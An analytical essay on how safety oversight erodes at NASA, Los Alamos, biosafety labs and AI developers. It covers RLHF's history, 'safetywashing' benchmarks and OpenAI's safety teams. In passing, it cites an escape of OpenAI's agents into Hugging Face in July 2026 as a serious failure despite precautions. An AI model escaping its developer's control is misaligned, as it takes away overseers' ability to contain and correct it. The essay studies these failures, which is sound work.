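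The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have the sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A programme manager could still argue for a waiver, but could no longer grant one or cut the budget of the engineers who refused it. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct authority over all the programme's safety staff.

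The idea came partly from the US Navy. In its nuclear propulsion and submarine safety programmes, the people who control technical requirements are separate from those who manage cost and schedule. When the board reported, the nuclear programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its directors serve for at least eight years, and its managers must examine a decision especially carefully when nobody has objected to it.

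### What NASA built

NASA began designing a new safety centre before the board published its recommendations. Vaughan recounts that when the report appeared, officials discovered that this centre was not the independent authority the board wanted. They kept the centre, which reviewed recurring anomalies that engineers had dismissed, and started work on a separate authority. The proposed authority was controversial inside NASA because it conflicted with people's ideas of who should be accountable and was hard to fit into existing operations.

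NASA's old habits hampered its effort to change its culture. In mid-December 2003, the agency asked contractors to bid for a study of its safety culture, with proposals due on 6 January, and later extended the deadline by only ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within three years. The winning firm trained managers to listen and encouraged engineers to speak up. Vaughan thought this was too narrow because it did not address schedule pressure or the distribution of power.

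Shuttle flights resumed in July 2005. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 requirements for returning to flight. The tank on the first flight shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again to redesign it.

At NASA's request, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues examined the new authority. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) found that it was not fully independent. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders had their own budgets and chain of command, but they relied on "trusted agents" who also worked on the projects under review and so were still exposed to project pressure. Much of the safety analysis also came from staff outside the authority. The authority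 could therefore make its own decisions but still rely on information that was not independent, much as the Flight Readiness Review had depended on project groups.

They also built a computer simulation of the shuttle programme from nine linked models, including models of launch rates, safety staffing and the new authority. They ran it 200 times, randomly varying the authority's settings by up to 30 per cent either way. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Even then, its effectiveness slowly declined, because success made safety look like a solved problem and money moved to more urgent work.

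In the unsuccessful runs, the authority had too few resources or too little support and soon lost credibility. Accidents later brought more money for safety, but by then the authority had too little credibility to make much use of it. Overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying. Dulac and colleagues concluded that the accumulation of waivers was a poor early warning because it became noticeable only when risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner. They also recommended watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, who would know which jobs carried influence.

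The three-quarters figure depends on the settings the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. NASA's programme for the authority also helped pay for the study. But the researchers' finding about trusted agents doesn't depend on the simulation, because the conflict was visible in the design itself.

NASA soon dropped the separate warrants and delegated technical authority through its field centres instead. This still formally separated technical decisions from programme managers, but the protection it gave would depend on who controlled the engineers' budgets and careers, which is where the 1986 reform had failed.

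### Does the same pattern exist at AI developers?

Barkett and colleagues argue that organisations building advanced AI are prone to the same kind of failure. They identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and oversight that weakens as overseers lose their independence.

Their first premise is that all four mechanisms preceded earlier disasters and are now present at AI developers. The second is that the mechanisms are more dangerous there because they operate together, whereas in the earlier cases they "appeared singly". The third is that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the mechanisms work through those processes.

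NASA's history strongly supports the last premise, since the Flight Readiness Review was thorough and people followed its rules. But it also contradicts the claim that the mechanisms used to appear one at a time. Vaughan describes schedule pressure, acceptance of anomalies and structural secrecy combining before both accidents, and the *Columbia* investigators also identified the safety office's lack of independence. Barkett and colleagues themselves find both production pressure and false assurance in the *Challenger* case. AI developers may be in a similar position to NASA, but the historical cases don't show that their position is worse.

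The paper's other two cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of the 737 MAX, a plane for which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification. Three Mile Island fits less well than *Challenger*. Operators had come to rely on informal workarounds, but they also misunderstood the reactor because its instruments gave confusing readings, and better reporting lines would not have fixed that. The paper acknowledges that most accounts explain the accident by the complexity of the plant.

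Their evidence about AI developers is uneven. Their claim about oversight is well supported, since developers run their own safety tests. Their claim that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof is less well supported. One of their sources for it is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, which describes imaginary teams rather than actual release decisions. As evidence of structural secrecy, they cite researchers who resigned and accused their companies of putting products first. But if leaders heard these warnings and chose to release anyway, that would suggest production pressure or honest disagreement rather than structural secrecy, which keeps warnings from reaching the people in charge.

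They also cite the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July 2026. This shows that a serious failure can happen despite a developer's precautions, but it was a much clearer warning than NASA usually got from eroded O-rings. Evidence of normalisation would have to come from what developers did afterwards, for example if they began to treat smaller escapes as routine.

A more basic problem is the choice of cases. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented in unusual detail, and they concede that such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Suppose that 90 of 100 companies in dangerous industries work under heavy production pressure, and three of the 100 have a disaster. Even if the pressure made no difference, someone who studied only the three disasters would have a 73 per cent chance of finding it in all of them.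 They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry it examined, from healthcare to rail. This makes it more likely that normalisation exists at AI developers too, but if it is that common, no one could predict a disaster from its presence alone.

The *Columbia* investigators partly avoided this problem by studying organisations with good safety records. Besides the Navy's programmes, they examined the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force launches. About 2.9 per cent of those launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The comparison supports the claim that independent oversight matters but does not prove it, because the board chose these organisations for their good records and they differed from NASA in other ways. The Navy's submarine safety programme, for instance, was also relatively well protected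 from budget pressure.

Barkett and colleagues write that AI developers should have an advantage because they know far more about these dangers than NASA did before *Challenger*. The second shuttle accident suggests that awareness may not help much. NASA had studied the first accident, rewritten its procedures and put astronauts into management. In 2003, it told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, and many of its staff saw no parallel between the two accidents.

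Records from AI developers could settle the question, whereas studying more old disasters would not. At NASA, investigators could count the waivers and see how long each had gone without review. If an AI developer similarly recorded each test it shortened or skipped, why, and who approved it, an outside reviewer could see whether exceptions were becoming standard practice. Since waivers rose late in the NASA simulation, the reviewer should also ask whether the company's best engineers still want to work for the team that can refuse exceptions.

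## Los Alamos and the biological laboratories

NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and information. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which makes the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons, had specialists who understood the danger and warned managers about it. Most of these specialists left after a near-accident in 2011, and in 2013 the laboratory halted work in its plutonium building. Biological laboratories rely more on committees, whose members often review their own colleagues' work.

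### Eight plutonium rods

Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction. This is called a criticality accident, and the burst of radiation can kill people nearby even if nothing explodes. At least 60 such accidents have happened since the start of the nuclear age, killing 21 people, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017). Most workers have no instinct for this danger, so they rely on criticality safety engineers, who write an evaluation for each operation showing that the plutonium will not start a chain reaction in normal work or after any credible mishap.

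On 11 August 2011, technicians wanted to photograph eight plutonium rods to impress their bosses. One of them placed the rods side by side in a glovebox (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves) that he had no permission to use, exceeding its posted limit by about 25 per cent. A few more rods could have started a chain reaction. A supervisor returning from lunch noticed and told a technician to move the rods apart. That was dangerous too, because the water in hands slows neutrons and reflects them back into the metal. The rules required everyone to leave and let specialists work out a safe way to separate them. Instead, a more senior official let other people in the room keep working.

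Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's top criticality specialist, said managers called him about 90 minutes after the discovery. He believed they had delayed because they didn't want the story in the newspapers.

The laboratory had known for years that its criticality programme was weak. In 2005, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, found that the programme relied on its experts' knowledge and did not meet federal requirements. A consortium of three private firms and the University of California then took over the laboratory, and could earn bonuses for meeting production deadlines. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, concluded that the laboratory had ten specialists and needed more than three times as many. A senior manager replied that the laboratory did not believe an accidental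 chain reaction was "credible". In 2007, the laboratory said it had set up an internal board to fix the problems, but federal officials who checked in 2010 found no record that the board had ever met.

Bowen also told the Center for Public Integrity that an official from URS, one of the private firms, often said the laboratory didn't need a criticality safety programme. Bowen said the official thought he could make more money by replacing the specialists with URS employees. Bowen was a party to the dispute, and the official did not answer the reporters' messages. But a government expert group reported in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management", and NNSA's head of safety at the time also blamed mismanagement for the departures.

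### How each departure weakened the next review

Bowen said that 12 of the 14 specialists left within about 18 months. Kupferer and McComb visited the laboratory for the safety board in May 2013 and found two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, helped by three part-time subcontractors (*Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2013). The laboratory had calculated that it needed 17.

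The remaining staff could not keep up. In the plutonium building, 110 of 419 operations had no criticality evaluation, and some of the recently updated evaluations left out fires and earthquakes. In 2006 the laboratory had started a plan to bring every evaluation up to standard, but it never finished, partly because of staff shortages. Hiring could not solve this quickly, because recruiting, training and qualifying new analysts would take three to five years.

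The departures therefore led to more departures. Some specialists left after managers ignored them. Those who stayed had more work and less time to examine each operation, so they were likely to raise fewer objections, which managers could take as a sign of progress.

The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2012 Annual Report on Nuclear Criticality Safety Programs* (2013) shows how this could happen. Los Alamos recorded 13 breaches of its criticality rules that year, three fewer than the year before. Its own staff found all of them, and the federal office there concluded that practice had improved. Two of the contractor's assessments found that the plutonium building had fully implemented its criticality programme. Yet the same report said that outside experts who visited found the programme "imploding" because of staff losses and managers' poor understanding of the risk. It also warned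 that merely counting breaches was the most dangerous measure of safety in common use, because it leads to under-reporting.

In the first half of 2013, the plutonium building alone had 15 breaches, as many as in all of 2012. People from outside the contractor found six of them. Jacobson (2014), in *DOE Report Outlines Criticality Safety Shortfalls*, reports 38 for the whole laboratory in the 2013 fiscal year. Work may have become more careless, or more people may have been looking, but in either case the low count for 2012 was poor evidence of safety.

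Kupferer and McComb described one breach that the safety board's own staff found. A container of plutonium or similar material was in a section of a glovebox where the rules allowed none. Several handlers and production managers argued that this was not a breach, because the box contained no liquid at the time. Senior managers overruled them, so the laboratory did reach the right answer, but only after outsiders had raised the problem.

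On 27 June 2013, the laboratory's director paused the building's programme work after officials in Washington noticed the departures and pressed for a halt. In a sense, the specialists' departures achieved more than their objections had, but only because people outside the laboratory could see they had gone and had the power to act. An organisation without such overseers could lose its specialists and carry on, which is one reason resignations from safety teams at AI developers matter.

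### The restart and a second wave of departures

The director allowed low-risk work to resume in November 2013. Riskier work followed in stages, and in September 2016 the laboratory declared the restart complete, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2018).

Officials and reporters disagreed about how fully work had resumed. In the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Klotz Responds To Center For Public Integrity’s Series On Safety Culture*, NNSA replied to the 2017 investigation that all paused operations in the building had resumed, and that no criticality accident had occurred at a Department of Energy site in nearly 40 years. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the laboratory still lacked permission to resume work with plutonium liquids. The safety board later said some liquid operations had been on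 hold for more than a decade, which is hard to reconcile with NNSA's claim that everything had resumed.

The two sides also disagreed about whether NNSA had penalised the contractor for its failures. NNSA said it had withheld more than $82 million in fees between 2013 and 2016 over safety and operational problems. The reporters stressed that the agency had proposed a fine of more than half a million dollars for poor criticality safety and then dropped it. The withheld fees were a much larger penalty, but they covered many problems, so managers may not have connected them with the treatment of a small group of specialists.

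By October 2018, the criticality division had 25 full-time staff, but only 11 were fully qualified. The laboratory's plan called for just over 25 qualified people. In October 2017, 242 of its roughly 400 evaluations still did not meet modern standards. The division's former leader estimated that the improvement plan would take 25 person-years on top of daily work, or more than two years for all 11 qualified staff if they did nothing else. The safety board's reviewers thought the laboratory could operate safely in the meantime if it properly followed its temporary precautions, but warned that without firm deadlines, the unfinished work could lead to "normalization of deviation", a process familiar from NASA.

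The same review gives an example of people working less carefully when nobody is watching. On 16 August 2017, the safety board's staff watched a crew cast plutonium and found its work careful and formal. The next day, the same crew moved plutonium without using a required checklist and put too much of it in a glovebox. An inspector who came only on the first day would have thought well of the crew. The laboratory responded by sending managers to watch more operations, but the reviewers doubted that this would improve work the managers did not watch.

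In 2021, a Department of Energy review found that none of the remaining deficiencies created a credible risk of a criticality accident, as the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021) reported. People then left again, and the number of qualified engineers at Los Alamos fell from 19 to 11 by the end of 2022, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Review* (2025).

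The second wave had more ordinary causes, at least in part. The board's staff found similar problems at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, which lost 26 criticality engineers in about two and a half years but hired 41. Across the sites, departures often left the remaining staff with more work, and mentors were tired of training newcomers who soon left. Many older employees had stayed for a pension that new recruits no longer get. A shrinking safety team is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of capture. The first wave is stronger evidence because a government expert group linked it to a loss of trust in managers.

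Los Alamos in 2011 resembles internal capture in an important respect. Managers who could bring in money by meeting production deadlines also controlled the criticality specialists' working conditions and decided whether to follow their advice. However, the contractor also stood to gain from safety, because the government offered a bonus for meeting basic criticality standards. Under the industry standard, managers should keep criticality specialists independent of operations "to the extent practicable". This is weaker protection than the independent technical authority proposed for NASA, which would have had its own budget.

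Fewer people now watch the laboratory from outside. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reported that the five-seat Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had only one member left. The board's staff continue to inspect, and its *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) found that NNSA's local office had about 75 per cent of its planned staff in May 2026. Managers there expected to lose more people, many of them involved in safety oversight, while work at the site was speeding up.

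### Biosafety committees and the colleagues they review

American universities usually review risky genetic research through institutional biosafety committees. The US National Institutes of Health requires one at each institution covered by the NIH Guidelines, its rules for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. A committee assesses the containment an experiment needs, the facilities, and the training of the people involved. Scientists need its approval before they start the riskier kinds of experiment, so the committee can block a project.

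An institutional biosafety committee must have at least five members, who together understand the science and its dangers. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. But the institution chooses all the members and may set the committee's procedures. Under the *Institutional Biosafety Committee Charter* (2021) of ACOM, a medical college, the dean appoints the chair and members can renew their three-year terms without limit. A dean who wants research to move quickly could keep a compliant chair for decades without breaking any rule.

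The people best able to judge an experiment often do similar work, perhaps in the same department. The Guidelines bar members from reviewing a project in which they take part or have a direct financial interest, but not from reviewing one by a friend, a head of department or a scientist who will soon review theirs. On a committee of the minimum size, the three insiders can outvote the two outsiders. Some institutions go further. Virginia Tech's *Policy Addressing Conflict of Interest for Members* also lists involvement in potentially competing work as a conflict.

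Institutions that work at the two highest containment levels must also appoint a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee. This officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and reports serious problems to the committee and the institution. The Guidelines do not list halting an experiment among the officer's duties, although an institution may grant that power. They also rely on the institution to report any significant violation or accident to NIH itself, normally within 30 days.

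### An infection at Texas A&M and live anthrax at the CDC

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*. Her doctors did not diagnose it until April. Federal rules on especially dangerous pathogens required the university to report such an exposure immediately to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). University officials knew about the infection but did not report it for about a year, until after an outside watchdog, the Sunshine Project, had asked for their records. The university had also failed to report blood tests suggesting that other workers had been exposed to Q fever.

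The CDC suspended the university's work with these pathogens in June 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. In testimony to Congress that October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, pointed to barriers to reporting and confusion over what counted as an exposure. Such confusion is a reasonable explanation for not reporting the Q fever results, since antibodies in the blood do not show when or where someone was exposed to the bacterium. It does not adequately explain why a confirmed case of brucellosis went unreported.

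The local biosafety committee could have done little to prevent the infection by approving or rejecting research plans, because the worker caught it during cleaning. After the diagnosis, though, officials only had to report what they knew, which required no extra expertise and no power to halt work. Reporting it would have brought federal inspectors to their own university.

In June 2014, scientists at the CDC did not themselves know that they were handling something dangerous. A laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical that staff expected to kill them, checked a sample for growth after only 24 hours, and then sent the material to other CDC laboratories that had less protection. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had been left in the incubator. The CDC offered treatment to dozens of employees who might have been exposed, and none became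 ill.

In its own report that July, the CDC said the main cause was the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. A reviewer might have asked for proof that the method killed anthrax spores, or suggested a harmless strain, which would have served the purpose. Nobody reviewed a plan, so the agency's safety staff had no opportunity to reject one. The CDC's director closed the laboratory and halted transfers of biological material from its high-containment laboratories. An outside advisory group later found that some staff feared the consequences of reporting accidents, so better plans alone might not bring mistakes to light.

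The NIH system would not necessarily have covered this experiment either. It applies to genetically modified material, and anthrax can kill people without modification. An institution may give its committee wider responsibilities, but the Guidelines do not require it.

### The stand-down at Fort Detrick

In late April 2025, NIH stopped all research at its Integrated Research Facility, where scientists studied Ebola and other deadly viruses at Fort Detrick, a military base in Maryland. NIH called this a safety stand-down and allowed only essential staff into the facility. It blamed personnel problems among contract workers that had "compromised the facility's safety culture". Wired reported that the facility's director was on administrative leave.

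NIH's first statement did not describe what had happened. An unnamed official at the health department told Fox News that one worker had made a hole in another's protective equipment after a personal quarrel. That would be sabotage, which is different from the gradual acceptance of risk at NASA. One person's act does not show that a facility has a poor safety culture, though colleagues failing to report it or supervisors failing to act might.

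The stand-down showed that NIH could immediately stop work at a facility it owned. At a university, it would have had to act through the institution or its funding.

### Knowledge, numbers and the power to stop work

The safety teams at Los Alamos and the CDC lacked different things. The Los Alamos specialists had the knowledge but could not make managers act on it, and when they left, the laboratory had too few specialists. It later rebuilt much of the team but again lost many of its members, so recruitment alone was not a lasting remedy. The CDC's reviewers did not know about the experiment because no one was required to show it to them. NIH had the power to stop work at Fort Detrick, but its brief explanation does not establish whether local safety staff had lacked knowledge, numbers or authority before it stepped in.

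Texas A&M doesn't fit any of the three. Officials knew about the infection and could have reported it, but they worked for the institution that stood to lose from a report. More staff or stronger powers would have made little difference unless someone with less to lose had also had a duty to report.

NIH has since made the committees more open. Its 2024 Guidelines required institutions to provide minutes to anyone who asked, and in 2025 it began requiring them to post newly approved minutes online. It also started a wider effort to modernise its biosafety rules. Public minutes could have helped a group like the Sunshine Project find a problem sooner, if the committee had heard about it and written it down. They would not have revealed the CDC's anthrax experiment, which had no reviewed plan, and institutions still choose their own committees.

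## Alignment researchers who built frontier models

Unlike the specialists at Los Alamos, who lost their influence and left, some safety researchers at AI companies gained influence, and critics say they used it to make AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that alignment researchers developed to teach AI systems what people want and that later helped turn language models into popular products.

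### From backflips to ChatGPT

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, with Dario Amodei among them, published a way to train AI systems on human preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a programmer to write a formula for reward, and a system may score well on the formula without doing what the programmer meant. Christiano's team instead showed people pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and asked which was better. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict their answers:

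P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards the model gives to clips A and B. If these are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. When people choose differently, training adjusts the rewards. The system then learns to act in ways that earn high rewards. People judged less than 1 per cent of its behaviour, but it learned to play Atari games and make a simulated figure do a backflip.

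The technique became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It had a real safety purpose because it let people convey aims they could not write down as a formula. Christiano also saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for them to check unaided.

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how alignment researchers then moved from games to language models, which at first were bad at following instructions. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with people. His colleague Geoffrey Irving recalled that the team decided simply to make the models stronger.

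In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion, so a company could offer a much smaller model that people liked better. Making a model do what its user asks was both the safety aim and the commercial one.

ChatGPT followed later that year. It combined ideas from InstructGPT with much of the code of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Another researcher who was at OpenAI at the time commented on the essay that they had told everyone involved this was a poor reason to work on it.

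Researchers disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano believes that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against him, but OpenAI's sentence reporting that result mentions only GPT-3, and Ngo adds that this GPT-3 had been trained on examples. If it had not, the result cannot separate the effect of human preferences from that of the examples. InstructGPT had also been trained to please the same kind of raters who then judged it, and Ngo conceded that allowing for this might greatly reduce its advantage. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, provides better evidence. He had expected RLHF to fail, but after his own researchers tried it, he concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

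### Anthropic's founders and GPT-3

Amodei also led the scaling up of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. It had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of its type. Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark helped write the paper that introduced it, and later founded Anthropic with Amodei and others.

Amodei argued that better safety research needed more capable models. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Inside OpenAI, Christiano apparently opposed the scaling, while Irving supported it. Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019 and persuaded colleagues to take large language models seriously. He helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

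Anthropic's first paper proposed training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The company reasoned that language models had become capable enough for researchers to work on alignment directly, and that researchers would need a good excuse not to. Ngo replies that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was building the system it proposed to make safe. But he credits the company for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT.

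He also withdrew his criticism of Amodei for not holding back a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Readers had replied that OpenAI delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

### The argument from self-deception

Ngo's case against his former colleagues has four premises:

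1. Alignment researchers meant to advance safety faster than capabilities.
2. Much of their work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic made AI more capable.
3. They justified this work by guessing what would have happened without it. Such guesses are hard to test, so a wish for money, prestige or importance can easily distort them.
4. Their community avoided criticising powerful people in public, so bad justifications went uncorrected.

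He concludes that work labelled "alignment research" no longer reliably makes the world safer. He uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goals, and argues that people who tend to do this should not be trusted with great power.

The history of RLHF strongly supports the second premise. Ngo's best example for the third is the "overhang" argument. If AI research stalls while computer chips keep improving, a later breakthrough could use all those chips at once and cause a sudden jump in capability. Some safety researchers therefore argued that faster progress now would mean slower, safer progress later. Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, until hardly anything remained to slow progress later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also used the argument. Ngo stopped believing him when he heard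 that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of chips.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, agreed in a reply that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter defended them, saying that if powerful AI arrives sooner, it will have fewer chips to run on, so progress should then be slower. But early progress could also increase investment in chips, so the argument needs an estimate of that increase, which the people who relied on it seldom gave.

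The evidence about motives is weaker. Ngo admits that prestige and money were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once voted down a critical post because he feared it would alienate the company, but this is evidence about only one person. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, left OpenAI for a small non-profit, which people who mainly wanted prestige would be less likely to do. Ngo answers that a job at a leading company brings diminishing returns after a few years. But an explanation based on ambition is hard to disprove if staying counts as evidence for it and leaving doesn't count against it.

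Ngo also doesn't claim that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably tell. One critic objected that many of the people he accuses accept some acceleration in exchange for other benefits, so Ngo must show that those benefits weren't worth it. Ngo says he is judging how they reasoned, not the outcome. His argument may be a good reason to distrust their judgement, but it can't establish that they made AI more dangerous.

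In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argued that safety work at AI companies helps them build better products, recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. In September 2025 he added that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as moderate accelerationists, first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then by founding a competitor. Unlike Ngo, he claims to know the overall effect, so he needs a credible account of how AI would have developed without these researchers.

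### How many safety tests measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, offers a way to measure the overlap. The researchers scored each model's capability using the first principal component of the models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. This component is the weighted sum of results that accounts for the most variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark and this capability score. A correlation of 1 means the benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

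A co-author of the study wrote in a comment on Ngo's essay that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. These benchmarks included tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which RLHF trains it to do. A developer could improve its results on such a test just by building a more capable model, and then present the improvement as progress on safety.

However, a correlation across models does not show that safety research caused the gains in capability, because more capable models may simply be safer in some respects. The other half of the benchmarks suggest that researchers can still separate some safety work from general progress, which Ngo has given up trying to do. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Their study used models available by 2024. Another commenter asked for figures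 from 2025 and 2026 models, which would show whether the pattern has lasted.

### What the defenders would need to show

Defenders of this work say that safety researchers need access to strong models, and many do believe this, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. But the article adds that some company employees report having little more access than academics. Marks gives a better argument for RLHF in particular. To tell what a more ambitious method adds, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, researchers must first know how well simple human feedback works.

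That justifies studying RLHF, but not necessarily using it in products or building the largest model. To justify those steps, defenders would have to name important safety findings that needed the most capable model of the time and that outsiders with access to it could not have made. They would also have to show that the ambitious methods followed. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither made much progress.

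Someone else might also have developed the technique anyway. A commenter similarly argued to Ellen that if careful people turn down jobs at AI companies, less careful people will take them. Ellen replied that a whole community can achieve more by refusing than one person can. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice and lists such jobs, told Ellen it still thought they could be the best step for some of its readers, including some roles outside safety.

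The difficulty with arguing that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway is that the most likely candidate was often another alignment researcher. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a team working on it, and each could cite the other two as proof that its own restraint would change nothing. Better evidence would be how close companies without such teams were to building a similar chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. One commenter on Ngo's essay guessed that the safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most, but showed no calculation. Even if RLHF was inevitable, a two-year delay might have been valuable.

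Finally, the gain in safety may outweigh the speed-up. Marks argues that today's models could be much worse, since they mostly don't cause the havoc they are capable of and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. He thinks alignment research probably deserves part of the credit, whereas Ngo puts most of it down to luck. A company could partly test whether the research helped by training otherwise similar models with and without a given safety technique and comparing how they behave. That experiment would not show what researchers could have achieved with the extra years if progress had been slower, so it could not establish whether the gain outweighed the speed-up.

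### Is this capture?

RLHF made AI more capable, but it did not remove a safety test or weaken anyone's power to stop a release. Advancing safety faster than capabilities was an informal aim among a community of researchers, and there is no sign that WebGPT broke a written rule at OpenAI. Outsiders can more easily judge Anthropic's later revision of its promise to pause development and OpenAI's dissolution of its Superalignment team, because they can compare both with public commitments.

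The history fits drift better than capture. The meaning of "alignment research" gradually widened to include work that a company would have wanted anyway, and nobody decided on the change as a whole. It would amount to capture if people who gained from building models also decided what counted as safety work, and used that power to move staff or money away from checks on those models. Company records could show whether this happened. Marks says that staff who aren't mainly motivated by safety can often do the alignment work that improves products. An auditor could therefore ask how much of a safety team's time goes on work that a product team would otherwise have paid for.

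Control over what safety researchers may publish comes closer to capture. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism. Changing this took months of internal lobbying, mostly against middle managers rather than leaders.

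These are individual recollections, and companies also have ordinary reasons to restrict publication. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work reveals how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it would also make models more commercially valuable, and to publish that he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or worry about helping competitors move faster.

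## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

A company that decides what its safety researchers may publish can also decide who they report to and whether their team continues. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI closed three teams with safety duties, repeatedly changed who ran a fourth, and fired three safety researchers for reasons still in dispute. It also cancelled the release of a new model because the model had done badly in internal safety tests.

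### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it later opened a for-profit subsidiary, headed by Sam Altman, which took billions of dollars from Microsoft but stayed under the control of the non-profit's board. The board therefore had formal authority to overrule the company's managers.

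In November 2023 the board tried to remove Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports an allegation that he had misled its members, most notably by making one of them believe, wrongly, that Tasha McCauley wanted to remove Helen Toner from the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he thought Altman had misled executives. But 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Sutskever came to support his return, and the attempt to remove him failed. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees could not give the investigators information confidentially.

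These complaints concerned Altman's honesty rather than a particular model or test, so the crisis is not an example of managers overruling a safety objection. But it showed that the board could do little with its formal power when nearly all the staff opposed it. The staff, whose work the board was there to restrain, had largely decided who would lead the company, and any later board would remember that before trying to stop a release.

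### A fifth of the computing power

Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. According to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, the company promised this work 20 per cent of its computing power over four years. Research on large models needs many chips, so the promise amounted to setting aside computing power that product teams could not use.

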